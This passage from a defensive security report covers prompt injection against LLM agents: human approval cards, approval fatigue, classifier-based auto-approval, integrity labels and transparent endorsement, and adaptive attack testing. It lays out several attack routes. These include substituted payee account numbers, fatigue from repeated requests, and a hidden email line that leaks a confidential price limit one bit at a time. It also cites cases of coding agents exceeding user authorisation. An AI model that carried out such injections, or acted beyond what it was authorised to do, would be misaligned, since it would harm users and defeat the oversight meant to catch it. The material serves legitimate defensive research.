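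Their reference system, ASU, puts a gateway on a separate machine between the agent and its tools:

1. The agent sends the gateway a tool call. The gateway rejects any argument it doesn't recognise, puts the call into a standard form Δ and computes a short fingerprint of it, h(Δ).
2. The gateway writes the approval card from Δ. The card lists every recipient and argument, makes invisible characters visible and puts the agent's own explanation in a separate box marked untrusted.
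3. The user approves on a phone, which signs a message containing h(Δ) and an identifier for this one request.
4. The gateway runs the call it stored in the first step and marks the approval as used. If the agent sends the call again with different arguments, the fingerprints don't match and nothing runs.

Kodathala and colleagues tested whether someone could change an action after the user had approved it. They could measure this in eight agent runtimes, and it was possible in four of them.

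ASU's card shows an origin for the whole request, but the agent supplies this origin and the card marks it as unverified. The card does not reliably show where each value came from. A system with integrity labels could reliably show the source of each value, as PerMIT does.

To measure how much it matters who writes the confirmation card, the researchers replayed 609 pairings of a user task and an attack from AgentDojo. In each, the agent described the action the user wanted but requested the attacker's. A program acted as the approver by comparing the card with the task. Attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the card and 3% when the gateway wrote it. Those 3% were actions that the policy allowed without asking for approval. Human approvers would do worse, because the program makes no mistakes in comparing the card with the task.

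The agent's explanation can undo the benefit of ASU's card. When the simulated approver believed whatever the agent wrote, 54% of attacks succeeded whether the approver saw ASU's card or the agent's own. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%. Kodathala and colleagues also tried 15 current language models as approvers, which mostly ignored the explanation. The models caught 30% of attacks from the agent's description alone and 98% from the card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests, or about 2% excluding refusals caused by placeholder text in the test messages.

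When the confirmation card showed only the payee and amount, attacks succeeded 20% of the time against a simulated approver that sometimes misses details, compared with 6% for the full card. Confirming on a phone instead of the agent's own computer made no measurable difference, but none of the attacks tampered with that computer's display.

Approvals that cover later actions need tight limits. ASU lets a user tick "allow similar" to approve later actions that differ only in the amount, up to a cap, and in some free text. Recipients and accounts can never vary. The permission lasts for one session, has a maximum number of uses and expires. In simulation, the success rate of attacks that redirected a later message fell from 20% to zero with this option when the approver usually read the card. With a careless approver, it rose from 30% to 70%, because one careless click also approved later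 actions.

### What better prompts do for people

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (November 2026), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues tested four approval interfaces on 80 human volunteers. Each volunteer used one interface and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, for a total of 960 decisions.

The research focused mainly on requests that look harmless on their own. In one example, the user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction leads the agent to build "report.csv" from the raw invoice rows, and the agent then asks the user for permission to send that file to the auditor. The user had already approved the recipient and the file name is ordinary, so only the file's history shows that sending it would violate the user's instruction.

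| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact tool arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's original restriction and a full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last interface quotes the user's restriction, shows the exact action beside the file's history, and states the combined effect in one place. It also links to the events behind that statement so the user can check them.

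Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Reorganising those facts reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this benefit is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Reorganising made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, and volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests either way.

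Even with the best interface, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They should have been suspicious, since reviewing requests was their only task and half the requests were malicious. Careful review also takes time. At 33 seconds per payment, a clerk would spend 55 minutes a day reviewing 100 payments.

### Habitual approval

People pay less attention when nearly every request is harmless. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most of the commands probably deserved approval.

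A controlled test gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study refused between 45% and 76% of unsafe requests, depending on the interface. The two tests used different requests, but the setting probably explains much of the gap between the results. Anthropic's testers were trying to get other work done, and each saw one dangerous prompt among many routine ones. A clerk who approves supplier payments is in much the same position, though the testers had less at stake because they weren't working on their own projects.

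Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, of which 158 describe actual harm, 49 a demonstrated attack and 83 a weakness. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those reports, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. For example, a prompt to run a Python setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Public reports can't show how often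 review fails, because people rarely report the prompts that worked.

A hijacked agent can also create fatigue by asking again and again. ASU allows one pending request per session, merges duplicates and locks the agent out after three refusals. In simulation, repeated requests always succeeded without these limits and still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time with them. Those rates depend on how careless the approver was assumed to be. None of the seven runtimes where this could be tested limited repeated requests.

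Collecting approvals from several people helps less than one might hope. PerMIT can pool them, so that once enough users have approved a value for a tool, later users no longer see a prompt. In a simulated community of 120 users, this saved each user 38% of the approvals. Suppose N users must approve, f of them work for the attacker, and each honest user notices a bad value with probability at least q. The chance that a bad value collects all its approvals is at most

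(1 − q)^(N − f)

plus a second term for values that someone has disputed. Jiang and colleagues used N = 10 in a test with live agents. If f = 0 and people notice 13.6% of bad values, as in Anthropic's test, the first term is about 23%. At 5%, it is about 60%. The true risk could be higher if the same convincing email has fooled many people in the same way, because the errors are then correlated.

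PerMIT's security tests used models and simulated users instead of people. Even with a version of the gate that accepted every request, attacks succeeded only 0% to 10% of the time, depending on the agent's model, so a careful user could have lowered the success rate by at most 10 percentage points in these tests.

### Lookalike values and the attacker's own evidence

A card that accurately shows a wrong value doesn't help if the value looks right. Kodathala and colleagues tested whether language models could catch attacks from the gateway's card, and the hardest to catch were those that openly substituted one value for another. The models caught 88% of these, and some accepted the new value when it was plausible. A clerk has even less chance of spotting a wrong ten-digit account number, because any ten digits look like an account number.

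Software does this comparison better than people do. If the register already contains an account number for the supplier, the card can show both numbers and mark the digits that differ. ASU similarly flags any recipient the user has never sent anything to.

An account number that appears only in the email is harder to confirm. A conscientious clerk might open the invoice, find the same number and approve the payment. That approval isn't robust endorsement, because the attacker wrote both copies of the number.

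The source line on a confirmation card can mislead the user. "Source: invoice 0417 from Acme Supplies" presents the attacker's claim as the system's own statement. A more accurate line would be "Source: email from acme-suppliers.com, first message from this domain, number not found in the register". Each part of that line comes from a record that the sender can't edit, and together they give the user a reason to check by phone.

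In a similar example from RTBAS, a user asks an agent to find a recipe for Lamingtons and buy any special ingredients. The shopping list comes from a website, so the label check fails and the system asks the user before buying anything. The user can judge that request well because most people know roughly what goes into a cake, but they have no similar knowledge for judging an account number.

### Fewer prompts or automatic checks

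Designers can reduce the number of prompts by setting fixed limits, checking labels, using a classifier or letting the user review changes in batches.

Fixed limits on what an agent can reach can reduce how often it has to ask the user. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox in which the operating system stops Claude Code from changing files outside its working folder or connecting to unapproved sites. Commands run freely inside those limits, and the user gets a prompt only when the agent tries to cross them. In Anthropic's internal use, this reduced permission prompts by 84% (*権限プロンプトの先へ*, 2025, the Japanese version of the post). InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since argued more generally for such limits over relying on prompts alone. For the mail assistant, the equivalent is a rule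 that payments can go only to accounts in the register.

Labels let a system ask the user only about calls that untrusted data could have influenced. On all but one task in a benchmark of accidental privacy leaks, RTBAS matched a perfect checker in which calls it ran without asking. On AgentDojo, it prevented every attack that violated its policy and reduced task completion by less than 2%. Neither test measured how well users would answer the remaining prompts.

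Claude Code's "auto mode" replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, which blocked 89.0% of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the test above. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%.

The classifier's other results are less clear-cut:

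- In sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval included a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Nobody assigned users to a mode at random, so the sessions may have differed in other ways.
- None of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average with permission checks switched off, so the models themselves did most of the work.
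- An earlier test, in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, used 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The classifier missed 17% of them. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's history.

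This classifier has a more basic weakness when checking account numbers. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tool results. This keeps an attacker's text away from it, but, as Anthropic acknowledges, it also means the classifier can't distinguish a value the agent looked up from one it made up. A payment to 4471902856 looks the same whether the number came from the register or a forged email. An integrity label records that difference, so a label check is a much better defense against value substitution.

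Wang and colleagues argue that people are still essential because requests are often ambiguous and only the user knows what they meant. They also note that none of the 21 systems in their survey, which ran to April 2026, used a model to decide whether an action fits the user's intent. Claude Code has since adopted such a check by default for many users, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

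The argument from intent is sound, but it only supports asking users questions they can answer. For example, a clerk knows whether the firm ordered the goods but would have to make a phone call to find out whose account 4471902856 is.

Hossain and colleagues suggest dividing the work along these lines. Their monitor, which tracks where each file's contents came from, would decide the cases it has evidence for and send people only those where evidence is missing, with the missing evidence noted on the card. They also used the monitor to block actions without asking anyone. With two small agent models, this reduced the number of attacked runs that ended in an unsafe action from 52 to 6 and from 58 to 7, out of 120 each. It also reduced the number of completed tasks by four in each set of 120 harmless runs.

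Asking the user to confirm fewer actions is dangerous if it removes prompts that would have stopped attacks. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who tires over a session. Attacks succeeded 35% of the time when the system asked about everything and 62% when it asked about nothing. When it asked only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded 31% of the time, but 25 of those 31 percentage points came from actions that the policy allowed without a prompt. The exact ordering of the three policies depends on how quickly the approver tires, which the researchers had to assume.

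Reviewing in batches works when the system can hold or reverse an action. YoloFS, the file system that Zhong, Liao and colleagues built in response to the 290 reports, keeps an agent's changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them at the end. On 112 routine tasks, it needed fewer user interactions than the usual prompts and had the same 99% success rate. A firm can't reliably recall a bank transfer, but it can queue the day's payments for someone to release together. The reviewer can then compare payments and more easily spot two invoices from one supplier with different account numbers.

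### Confirming the payee account

For the mail assistant, the register check described earlier settles most payments without a prompt. When that check fails, the accounts staff get a card like this:

| Line on the card | Content | Where the software gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pay $80,000 to 4471902856 | The stored tool call |
| Account on file | 4471908256, with the differing digits marked | The supplier register |
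| Source of the new number | Email from acme-suppliers.com, first message from this domain | The mail server's records |
| User's instruction | "Pay invoices that match an open order" | The original request |
| Confirmation | An empty box for the number that the supplier gives by phone | The clerk, who calls the number already on file |

The confirmation card has the clerk type the digits into an empty box, because a tired clerk would press an "approve" button without checking. Code compares the typed digits with those in the stored payment call, and the payment goes ahead only if they match. The card leaves out the assistant's summary of the email because the summary would repeat the attacker's argument.

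The approval lets the assistant make this payment once. Changing the account in the register needs separate approval. If the clerk refuses, the assistant doesn't ask about the same invoice again, no matter how many reminders the sender writes.

The software can't check whether the clerk phoned the supplier or copied the number from the email. For a large payment, the firm could have a second person who can't see the email make the call.

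## Checking what secrets could have shaped the value

A value can be unsafe to endorse even when nothing in it is false, because whoever wrote it may have based it on information they cannot read. Cecchetti and colleagues found that earlier programming languages with label checking ignored this problem. They propose transparent endorsement, which lets a program endorse data only if whoever supplied it could also read it. An attacker can still send any value they like, but they cannot base it on secrets they cannot read.

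### The sealed-bid auction

Alice and Bob each send a bid to an auctioneer they both trust, and neither should learn the other's bid until both are final. The auction runs as follows:

1. Alice sends her bid. Its label records that she wrote it and that nobody may read it unless she and Bob both agree.
2. The auctioneer endorses the bid, so that Alice can no longer change it on her own, and broadcasts it with the same restriction on reading.
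3. Bob sets his bid to Alice's bid plus one. The label rules allow this because the result is exactly as secret as the number it came from.
4. The auctioneer endorses Bob's bid and broadcasts it.
5. The auctioneer declassifies both bids, and Bob wins by the smallest possible margin.

In *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, Kanniwadi and Myers (2026) define "mauling" as changing data as a function of something one may not be able to read. Bob can therefore maul Alice's bid without seeing it. On Unix, for example, a process that can write to a file but not read it can still blank out the first page. Some encryption schemes also let people alter a hidden message predictably without decrypting it.

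The mistake is in step 4, where the auctioneer accepts the number as Bob's own choice although it depends on a bid he has never seen. Labeling each bid so that its own bidder can read it fixes this. Bob's bid then cannot contain anything computed from Alice's, because her secret is not allowed to flow into a variable that Bob can read. Kanniwadi and Myers point out that the original, stricter secrecy label made the program less secure.

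### The password checker

The same mistake can let someone log in without knowing the password. A simple checker has two steps:

`g = endorse(guess)`
`return declassify(g == password)`

A password checker endorses the guess, which comes from an outsider, and declassifies the yes-or-no result of comparing it with the password. Suppose the programmer labels the guess secret as a precaution. Faulty or malicious code elsewhere in the program can then pass the password itself as the guess, since secret data may flow into a secret variable. The comparison succeeds, and the outsider gains access without knowing the password.

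If the guess is public instead, the label rules prevent the password from influencing it. The guesser can then succeed only by knowing the password or guessing it correctly.

### The mirror rule for secrets

Transparent endorsement is the counterpart of an older rule, robust declassification, which requires that an attacker cannot influence what a program declassifies. Kanniwadi and Myers illustrate a violation with the assignment `p := u * s`, where `p` is public, `s` is secret and `u` is an untrusted variable that starts at zero. An attacker who only watches sees `p` become zero and learns nothing about `s`, but one who first sets `u` to one sees the secret.

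Robust declassification does not prevent the auction attack, because the auctioneer endorses both bids before declassifying them. The bids then count as trusted, which satisfies the rule. Endorsement can therefore bypass robust declassification unless it has its own rule. Each rule uses one half of the label to limit changes to the other half: declassifying data requires enough integrity, and endorsing it requires that the data not be too secret.

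From the point of view of a particular attacker, this divides data into four classes:

| | Trusted | Untrusted |
|---|---|---|
| **Public** | Needs no relabelling | A program may endorse it |
| **Secret** | A program may declassify it | A program may do neither |

### The typing rule

Cecchetti and colleagues' type system enforces this before the program runs. A label ℓ has a confidentiality part, ℓ→, and an integrity part, ℓ←. As before, ⊔ combines labels, and a ⊑ b means that data labelled a may flow to b. Here b can be more secret or less trusted than a, but not less secret or more trusted.

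The new symbol ∇, called the "voice", converts a requirement for reading into an equally strong requirement for writing, so that ∇(p→) = p←. If only someone with Alice's authority can read a value, its voice is the integrity of data that only someone with Alice's authority can write.

A program may contain the instruction `endorse e to ℓ` if all four of these premises hold:

| Premise | Meaning |
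|---|---|
| Γ; pc ⊢ e : ℓ′ says τ | Given the variable types in Γ, e produces a value of type τ with the current label ℓ′ |
| ℓ′→ = ℓ→ | The endorsement does not change how secret the value is |
| pc ⊑ ℓ | The data that led the program to this instruction is no more secret and no less trusted than the new label allows |
| ℓ′← ⊑ ℓ← ⊔ ∇((ℓ′ ⊔ pc)→) | The value has enough integrity for its level of secrecy |

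The last premise, the transparency check, requires that anyone who could have influenced the value either still counts as a possible influence under the new label or can read the value. The premise includes the program-counter label because the decision to endorse could also reveal a secret, although the second and third premises already rule that out.

The matching premise for declassification is ℓ′→ ⊑ ℓ→ ⊔ Δ((ℓ′ ⊔ pc)←), where Δ converts in the opposite direction, from integrity to confidentiality.

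For the password checker, let T be the fully trusted checker and U the outsider. The symbol ⊥← stands for no integrity at all, meaning that anyone might have written the data. A secret guess has the label T→ and no integrity. Endorsing it to T would require

⊥← ⊑ T← ⊔ ∇(T→) = T←

which is false, because data that anyone might have written may not flow to a place reserved for T's data. A public guess has the label U←. As no authority is needed to read it, its voice is ⊥←, and the premise becomes

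U← ⊑ T← ⊔ ⊥← = ⊥←

which is true, since any data may flow to the least trusted level.

In the auction, A ∧ B means the combined authority of Alice and Bob. Endorsing Bob's original bid would require

B← ⊑ (A ∧ B)← ⊔ ∇((A ∧ B)→) = (A ∧ B)←

This is false because Bob's authority alone is weaker than the combined authority needed to read the bid. Once Bob can read his own bid, its voice is B←. The right-hand side then becomes (A ∧ B)← ⊔ B←, which equals B←, so the endorsement passes.

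The premise also blocks a trick that Wittbold and Johnson described in 1990. A program picks a random secret bit x and sends it to an agent H, who has access to secrets. The program reads a bit y in reply and publishes x ⊕ y, where ⊕ gives 1 if the two bits differ. The x is supposed to hide y, but H can take another secret bit z and reply with z ⊕ x, so the program publishes x ⊕ (z ⊕ x) = z. Publishing the result relies on an implicit endorsement of H's reply, and that endorsement fails the check because the reply is both secret and untrusted.

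### What the type system guarantees

The strongest guarantee covers data that is both secret from an attacker and open to their influence. Suppose a program passes the type checker and has an input x of this kind. Run it with two different values of x, and let t¹ and t² be the resulting traces, which record every labelled value the program creates or relabels. Cecchetti and colleagues prove that

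t¹ ≈ t² on everything that is public or trusted

Secret, untrusted data therefore stays noninterfering no matter how many `endorse` and `declassify` instructions the program contains. Earlier languages let a program endorse such data and then declassify it, which is how Bob's bid got through.

Transparent endorsement is a condition on four runs. Eilers, Matache and Rehman (2019) draw these runs as a square in *Security-Typed Languages*, a set of notes from Myers's lectures. Two runs use one secret and two use another. Within each pair, the attacker tries two different inputs. If the attacker's inputs make no difference to trusted data under the first secret, they must make no difference under the second. A secret therefore must not determine how much influence an attacker has. The formal definition excludes some uninteresting secrets, for example when an attacker selects one of several secret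 values that happen to be the same.

This version of the guarantee applies only to programs that never declassify anything, and the matching one for robust declassification applies only to programs that never endorse anything. Most useful programs do both, so Cecchetti and colleagues define a broader property, nonmalleable information flow, which allows earlier relabelling to influence later relabelling but still excludes raw secrets and raw untrusted input. Every program that passes their type checker has this property.

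### The 2026 reformulation

A drawback of the original definition is that it depends on how the code is written. Each `endorse` and `declassify` adds an event to the trace, and the definition compares those events as well as the program's behaviour. In 2026, Kanniwadi and Myers replaced it with a definition based only on behaviour, under which a program is secure if an attacker who can maul data gains nothing over one who cannot.

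They borrow the method from cryptography. A real attacker may set an untrusted variable to any function of the program's state, including parts the attacker cannot read. An ideal attacker has to supply an explicit value. For a program p, the requirement is

for every real attacker Aᵣ there is an ideal attacker Aᵢ such that ⟦p | Aᵣ⟧ ≈ ⟦p | Aᵢ⟧

where ⟦p | A⟧ is what happens when p runs alongside A, meaning the trusted outputs together with whatever A reveals. The two must match for every starting state. In the auction, the real Bob beats Alice whatever she bids. An ideal Bob has to name a number, and Alice might have bid more, so no ideal attacker matches him and the program is insecure.

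Changing the limits on the ideal attacker gives the related properties:

| Property | How the ideal attacker may change untrusted data | May the ideal attacker read public data? |
|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | Not at all | No |
| Robust declassification | Not at all | Yes |
| Transparent endorsement | By supplying explicit values | No |
| Nonmalleable information flow | By supplying explicit values | Yes |

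The old and new definitions agree on the auction but disagree on a version edited to always return 0. Kanniwadi and Myers's definition accepts the edited program because Bob's bid no longer affects anything. The original definition rejects it because the faulty endorsement still appears in the trace. The new result matches the program's behaviour better, but an auditor may prefer the old one because the endorsement would become exploitable if someone edited the program to use the bids again.

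The two definitions also handle self-defeating attacks differently. In an example from Kanniwadi and Myers that both definitions accept, a program copies the untrusted variable `u1` into the public variable `p` if the secret `s` is true. Otherwise it sets `p` to `1 - u2`, where `u2` is also untrusted. Both untrusted variables start at zero, so a passive attacker learns `s` from `p`, which is 0 if `s` is true and 1 if it is false. An attacker who sets `u1` to 1 makes `p` equal 1 in both cases and learns less than the passive attacker. The original definition compares attacks with one another, so it needs a complicated extra condition to exclude "inept" attackers like this one. The new definition needs no such condition, because a passive attacker who already knows `s` can easily imitate one who has learned nothing.

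Kanniwadi and Myers also prove that in a program that passes their type checker, every attacker is equivalent to one who can only supply explicit values to `endorse` instructions and read the results of `declassify` instructions. An auditor can therefore concentrate on those instructions. The proof assistant Rocq has checked the proofs, which run to about 5,000 lines. The theorem does not cover information leaked by whether a program finishes, and the programs cannot make random choices.

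### A price list in the wrong context

Neither paper applies these rules to language models. The following application to the mail assistant is this report's own, except where it cites a source.

Suppose the quarantined model reads a supplier's email along with the firm's confidential price list, which gives the most the firm will pay for each item. The assistant asks the model whether the email needs a reply today. If the answer is "true", the assistant sends a standard acknowledgement. Otherwise, it does nothing. The email contains a hidden instruction to answer "true" if the firm's limit for steel brackets is above $40.

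If the model obeys, the supplier can learn whether the limit is above $40 from whether an acknowledgement arrives, even though the answer is a boolean and the acknowledgement contains only fixed text and goes to the right person. Each further email can halve the remaining range, so ten emails are enough to find any whole-dollar limit from $1 to $1,024.

The four runs look like this, with each cell showing the answer that the assistant endorses:

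| The firm's limit | Ordinary email that needs no reply | Email with the hidden line |
|---|---|---|
| $35 | false | false |
| $45 | false | true |

The hidden line changes nothing when the limit is $35, but it changes a trusted value when the limit is $45. The secret therefore determines how much influence the supplier has, which transparent endorsement is meant to prevent.

To apply the typing rule, let F be the firm and S the supplier, and assume that the firm has all the authority the supplier has, as T does over U in the password example. The answer depends on both the email and the list, so it is as secret as the list and as untrusted as the email, which gives it the label F→ ∧ S←. Endorsing it to F would require

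S← ⊑ F← ⊔ ∇(F→) = F←

which is false. If the model reads only the email, the answer's label is S← and the premise is S← ⊑ F← ⊔ ⊥← = ⊥←, which is true. The supplier can still choose the answer, but only from what they already know.

The endorsed answer would still carry a secret label, so a system that tracked secrets everywhere would have to declassify something before sending the acknowledgement. Robust declassification would not allow this while the answer was untrusted, but endorsing the answer removes that obstacle. Some agents would send the acknowledgement without this check. Garby and colleagues point out that FIDES does not track secrets through branches that depend on data.

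Dongol (2026) proves in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that a very similar agent leaks. Its quarantined model can read the user's private notes, and its plan sends the attacker the constant 1 or 0, depending on the model's answer. Either message passes the label check because constants are public, but an injection can make the answer depend on the notes, so the message reveals something about them. In Dongol's model, the attacker can set the answer to any function of everything the query gives the quarantined model, including secrets. This is mauling, although he doesn't use the term.

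Relative security is a looser standard than transparent endorsement. It compares an agent with a reference version that has the same plan and the same monitor but never obeys injected instructions. A leak counts against the agent only if the reference version could not have leaked the same information. For example, an assistant that sends the user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting may also send it in response to an injection, because a genuine request would have revealed it anyway. Relative security allows useful disclosures that the transparency rule might block, but someone has to prove that each agent meets it, whereas the transparency rule needs only labels.

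### Keeping secrets out of the model's input

The firm may have a good reason to compare an email with its price list. It can do this safely by following the structure of the password checker:

1. The quarantined model reads only the email and returns the quoted price as a number.
2. The assistant endorses the number.
3. Ordinary code compares it with the limit in the price list.
4. The assistant accepts or declines the quote, which reveals the result of the comparison.

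As with the password guess, the supplier still learns one bit from each answer and could search for the limit by sending a series of quotes. The transparency rule does not prevent this, so the firm should cap the number of quotes it answers, as a login page caps guesses.

A direct equivalent of the auction attack is possible when the quarantined model reads three suppliers' quotes together. One supplier can write in its email, "Our price is one dollar less than the lowest other quote." A helpful model may work out that number and return it. The supplier then wins the order at the highest price that still beats the competition, without seeing a competitor's quote. Reading each quote in a separate call prevents this, because the model then has no other prices to work from.

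An agent could check for these cases at run time. Suppose the label on each input x lists its possible writers, W(x), and its permitted readers, R(x). For a call with inputs x₁ to xₙ, let K be the people whom the new label still counts as possible influences. The agent may endorse the answer only if

W(x₁) ∪ … ∪ W(xₙ) ⊆ K ∪ (R(x₁) ∩ … ∩ R(xₙ))

Every writer outside K must be allowed to read every input, including the question, the list of permitted answers and anything left over from an earlier conversation. If the planner asks "Is this quote below $42?", the question itself contains the secret. A model that the firm has fine-tuned on confidential documents also brings in secrets. The data that led the planner to make the call needs the same check.

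| Question for the quarantined model | What it reads | Does the answer pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Which category is this email? | The email | Yes |
| Does this email accept our offer? | The email and the offer the firm sent to that supplier | Yes, because the supplier has already seen the offer |
| Is this quote within our limit? | The email and the price list | No, so code should do the comparison |
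| Which of these quotes is lowest? | Emails from three suppliers | No, so each email needs its own call |

The result depends on the labels, not on the email's content, so the sender cannot get past the check by writing a persuasive email. But the labels have to be right. If someone marks the price list as public, the endorsement in the first example passes.

### What the rule still allows

The false shipping notice described earlier passes the transparency check because the supplier wrote it using only their own knowledge and can read it. Value substitution also passes, because a fraudster knows their own account number.

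The rule also doesn't help if the secret has already leaked, because the labels cover only what the system itself has let people read. For example, if an employee tells the supplier about the $45 limit, the supplier can quote exactly $45.

Transparent endorsement is therefore useful only alongside another check. For the payee account, comparing the number with the supplier register determines whether it is right. The transparency rule requires the quarantined model to extract the number without access to the register. Otherwise, an attacker could send an email telling the model to return whatever number the register lists for another supplier, and the comparison would succeed.

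### Whether any agent system enforces it

Ordinary software can already enforce transparent endorsement. Cecchetti and colleagues built it into Flame, an add-on for the programming language Haskell. The compiler rejects the insecure version of the auction's receiving function and accepts the secure one. They also used Flame for the password check in a small memo-sharing web application. Viaduct, a compiler for distributed cryptographic programs, uses a similar type system.

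No agent system covered here enforces this rule. LLMbda comes closest because its programs endorse data explicitly and every value carries both halves of the label. But its `endorse` instruction does not check who could read the value, and Garby and colleagues cite nonmalleable information flow only as related work. Their email example happens to satisfy the rule because the quarantined conversation starts empty and receives only the email. If a programmer added a secret price list to that conversation, `endorse` would still accept the result. LLMbda's insulated theorem guarantees that the list cannot affect public data, but the list could still shape a value that the program then treats as trusted. Adding the transparency check looks feasible because the interpreter has the necessary labels when it runs `endorse`.

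Other systems have some of what the rule needs:

- *Language-Based Agent Control* uses labels that record both who may observe data and which sources influenced it, which is the information the check requires.
- CaMeL has a strict mode that also labels values with the conditions that led to them. Dongol expects this to close the leak through branches, but has not yet analysed it.
- *GIF* (2026) estimates how strongly the labelled parts of a model's input influenced its output, and then has a separate component decide whether to allow the flow. One version of this component is another language model. The paper leaves formal rules for such decisions to future work.

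SPA satisfies the rule trivially because it never endorses anything.

A builder can get most of the benefit without this machinery by starting each quarantined call with an empty context and giving it text from one outsider, a question, and a list of answers the firm would be willing to publish.

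## Testing and auditing the places where data is endorsed

Every method described so far depends on decisions made while building the agent, such as who may edit the supplier register or which tools accept a tag. Those decisions can become wrong even if nobody changes the endorsement code. A firm therefore needs a record of each endorsement that an auditor can compare with the running system, and a test that fails if the check stops working.

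### The audit record

Each endorsement needs six entries:

| Entry | What to write down | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Everyone who could have written the value or anything read alongside it | Writing "the supplier" when anyone can send the email |
| Type | The exact set of permitted answers | Writing "URL" or "file name" |
| Evidence | What the system compares the value with, and who can edit that | Counting a second copy from the same sender |
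| Actions unlocked | Every branch and tool argument that accepts the value once it is trusted | Listing only the action the designer had in mind |
| Duration | When the trusted label ends | Leaving it in force after the task |
| Revocation | Who can withdraw the label, and how they find what depended on it | Correcting the original but not the copies |

Seip and colleagues publish something close to the second and third entries for SA-CUA. For each goal in their tests, they list the value's type, the correct value and a way to endorse it.

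Tests tend to miss problems caused by how long endorsements last. Seip and colleagues erase every endorsement between runs, which keeps the runs comparable but rules out any attack that relies on an old endorsement. PerMIT's stored approvals outlast a task, so testing them takes at least two sessions. In the first, a clerk approves a supplier's account number for a small payment. In the second, months after the firm has dropped that supplier, an invoice asks for a large payment to the same account.

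Revoking an endorsement is difficult because other values may already depend on the endorsed one. Garby and colleagues suggest permanently marking endorsed values, which would help because anything computed from a marked value also carries the mark. But the mark is a single bit and cannot identify which endorsement was at fault, so the log should give each endorsement its own number.

### Choosing the attacks

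To attack an endorsement step, an attacker has to supply a false value of the right type, such as the wrong account number. An agent that resists every injected instruction can still accept that number and pay the wrong account.

Some of this testing needs no persuasive emails. If the attacker can choose any answer the type permits, the tester can replace the quarantined model with a stub, a small program that returns whatever the tester picks. For the mail assistant's category tag, eight answers cover everything an attacker could send. Nobody can try all ten billion account numbers, but a tester can pick the awkward ones:

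- another supplier's account number;
- an account that the supplier has closed;
- the right number with extra digits at the end;
- the right number written in digits from another alphabet.

The tester should also try changing a value's type to reach a weaker check. For example, SA-CUA refuses a boolean that the planner has relabelled as a choice from a list. Garby and colleagues provide six tiny programs that test their `endorse` instruction, including one with an invalid target label and one that tries to make a secret public. Similar programs would make good regression tests for any system that uses labels.

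Wherever a check relies on a model's judgement, tests should use an attacker who can adapt. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that defences outside the model, such as CaMeL and FIDES, have mostly been tested against attacks written before the defence existed. They assume an attacker who knows the whole design and can revise an attack repeatedly, but cannot alter the model or the code that enforces the policy.

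Narisetty and colleagues ran such a test on Progent, a system that checks each tool call against privilege rules. Progent reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. This is weak evidence that Progent resists adaptive attackers, because an adaptive attack that does worse than the standard ones is probably not a good attack. Narisetty and colleagues used a single attack template and a small model, and they draw only a tentative conclusion. Adaptive attacks did far better than fixed ones against the detectors described earlier.

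An attack success rate is also hard to interpret without the attacker's budget. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% at the largest budget. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, counts a whole adaptive attack as one trial with a fixed budget, however many steps it takes. Counting each failed attempt separately would make the defence look stronger than it is.

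An agent can also pass a test for reasons unrelated to its defences. Seip and colleagues noticed that some attacks in WASP required many more steps than the user's task, so an agent might fail to carry them out only because they were too long. They varied the number of steps to distinguish this from real resistance. Models also took "localhost" in an address as a sign of a mock website, so the researchers gave the test sites realistic names.

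### Counting the outcomes

A run can end with the attacker's goal reached, the user's task completed, or neither. The third outcome, a harmless failure, needs to be counted separately because an agent that does nothing would stop every attack. On RTC-value with the Qwen model, CaMeL's version for computer use and SA-CUA both stopped every attack, but they failed harmlessly in 81.2% and 49.1% of runs, respectively, compared with 17.9% for the unprotected agent.

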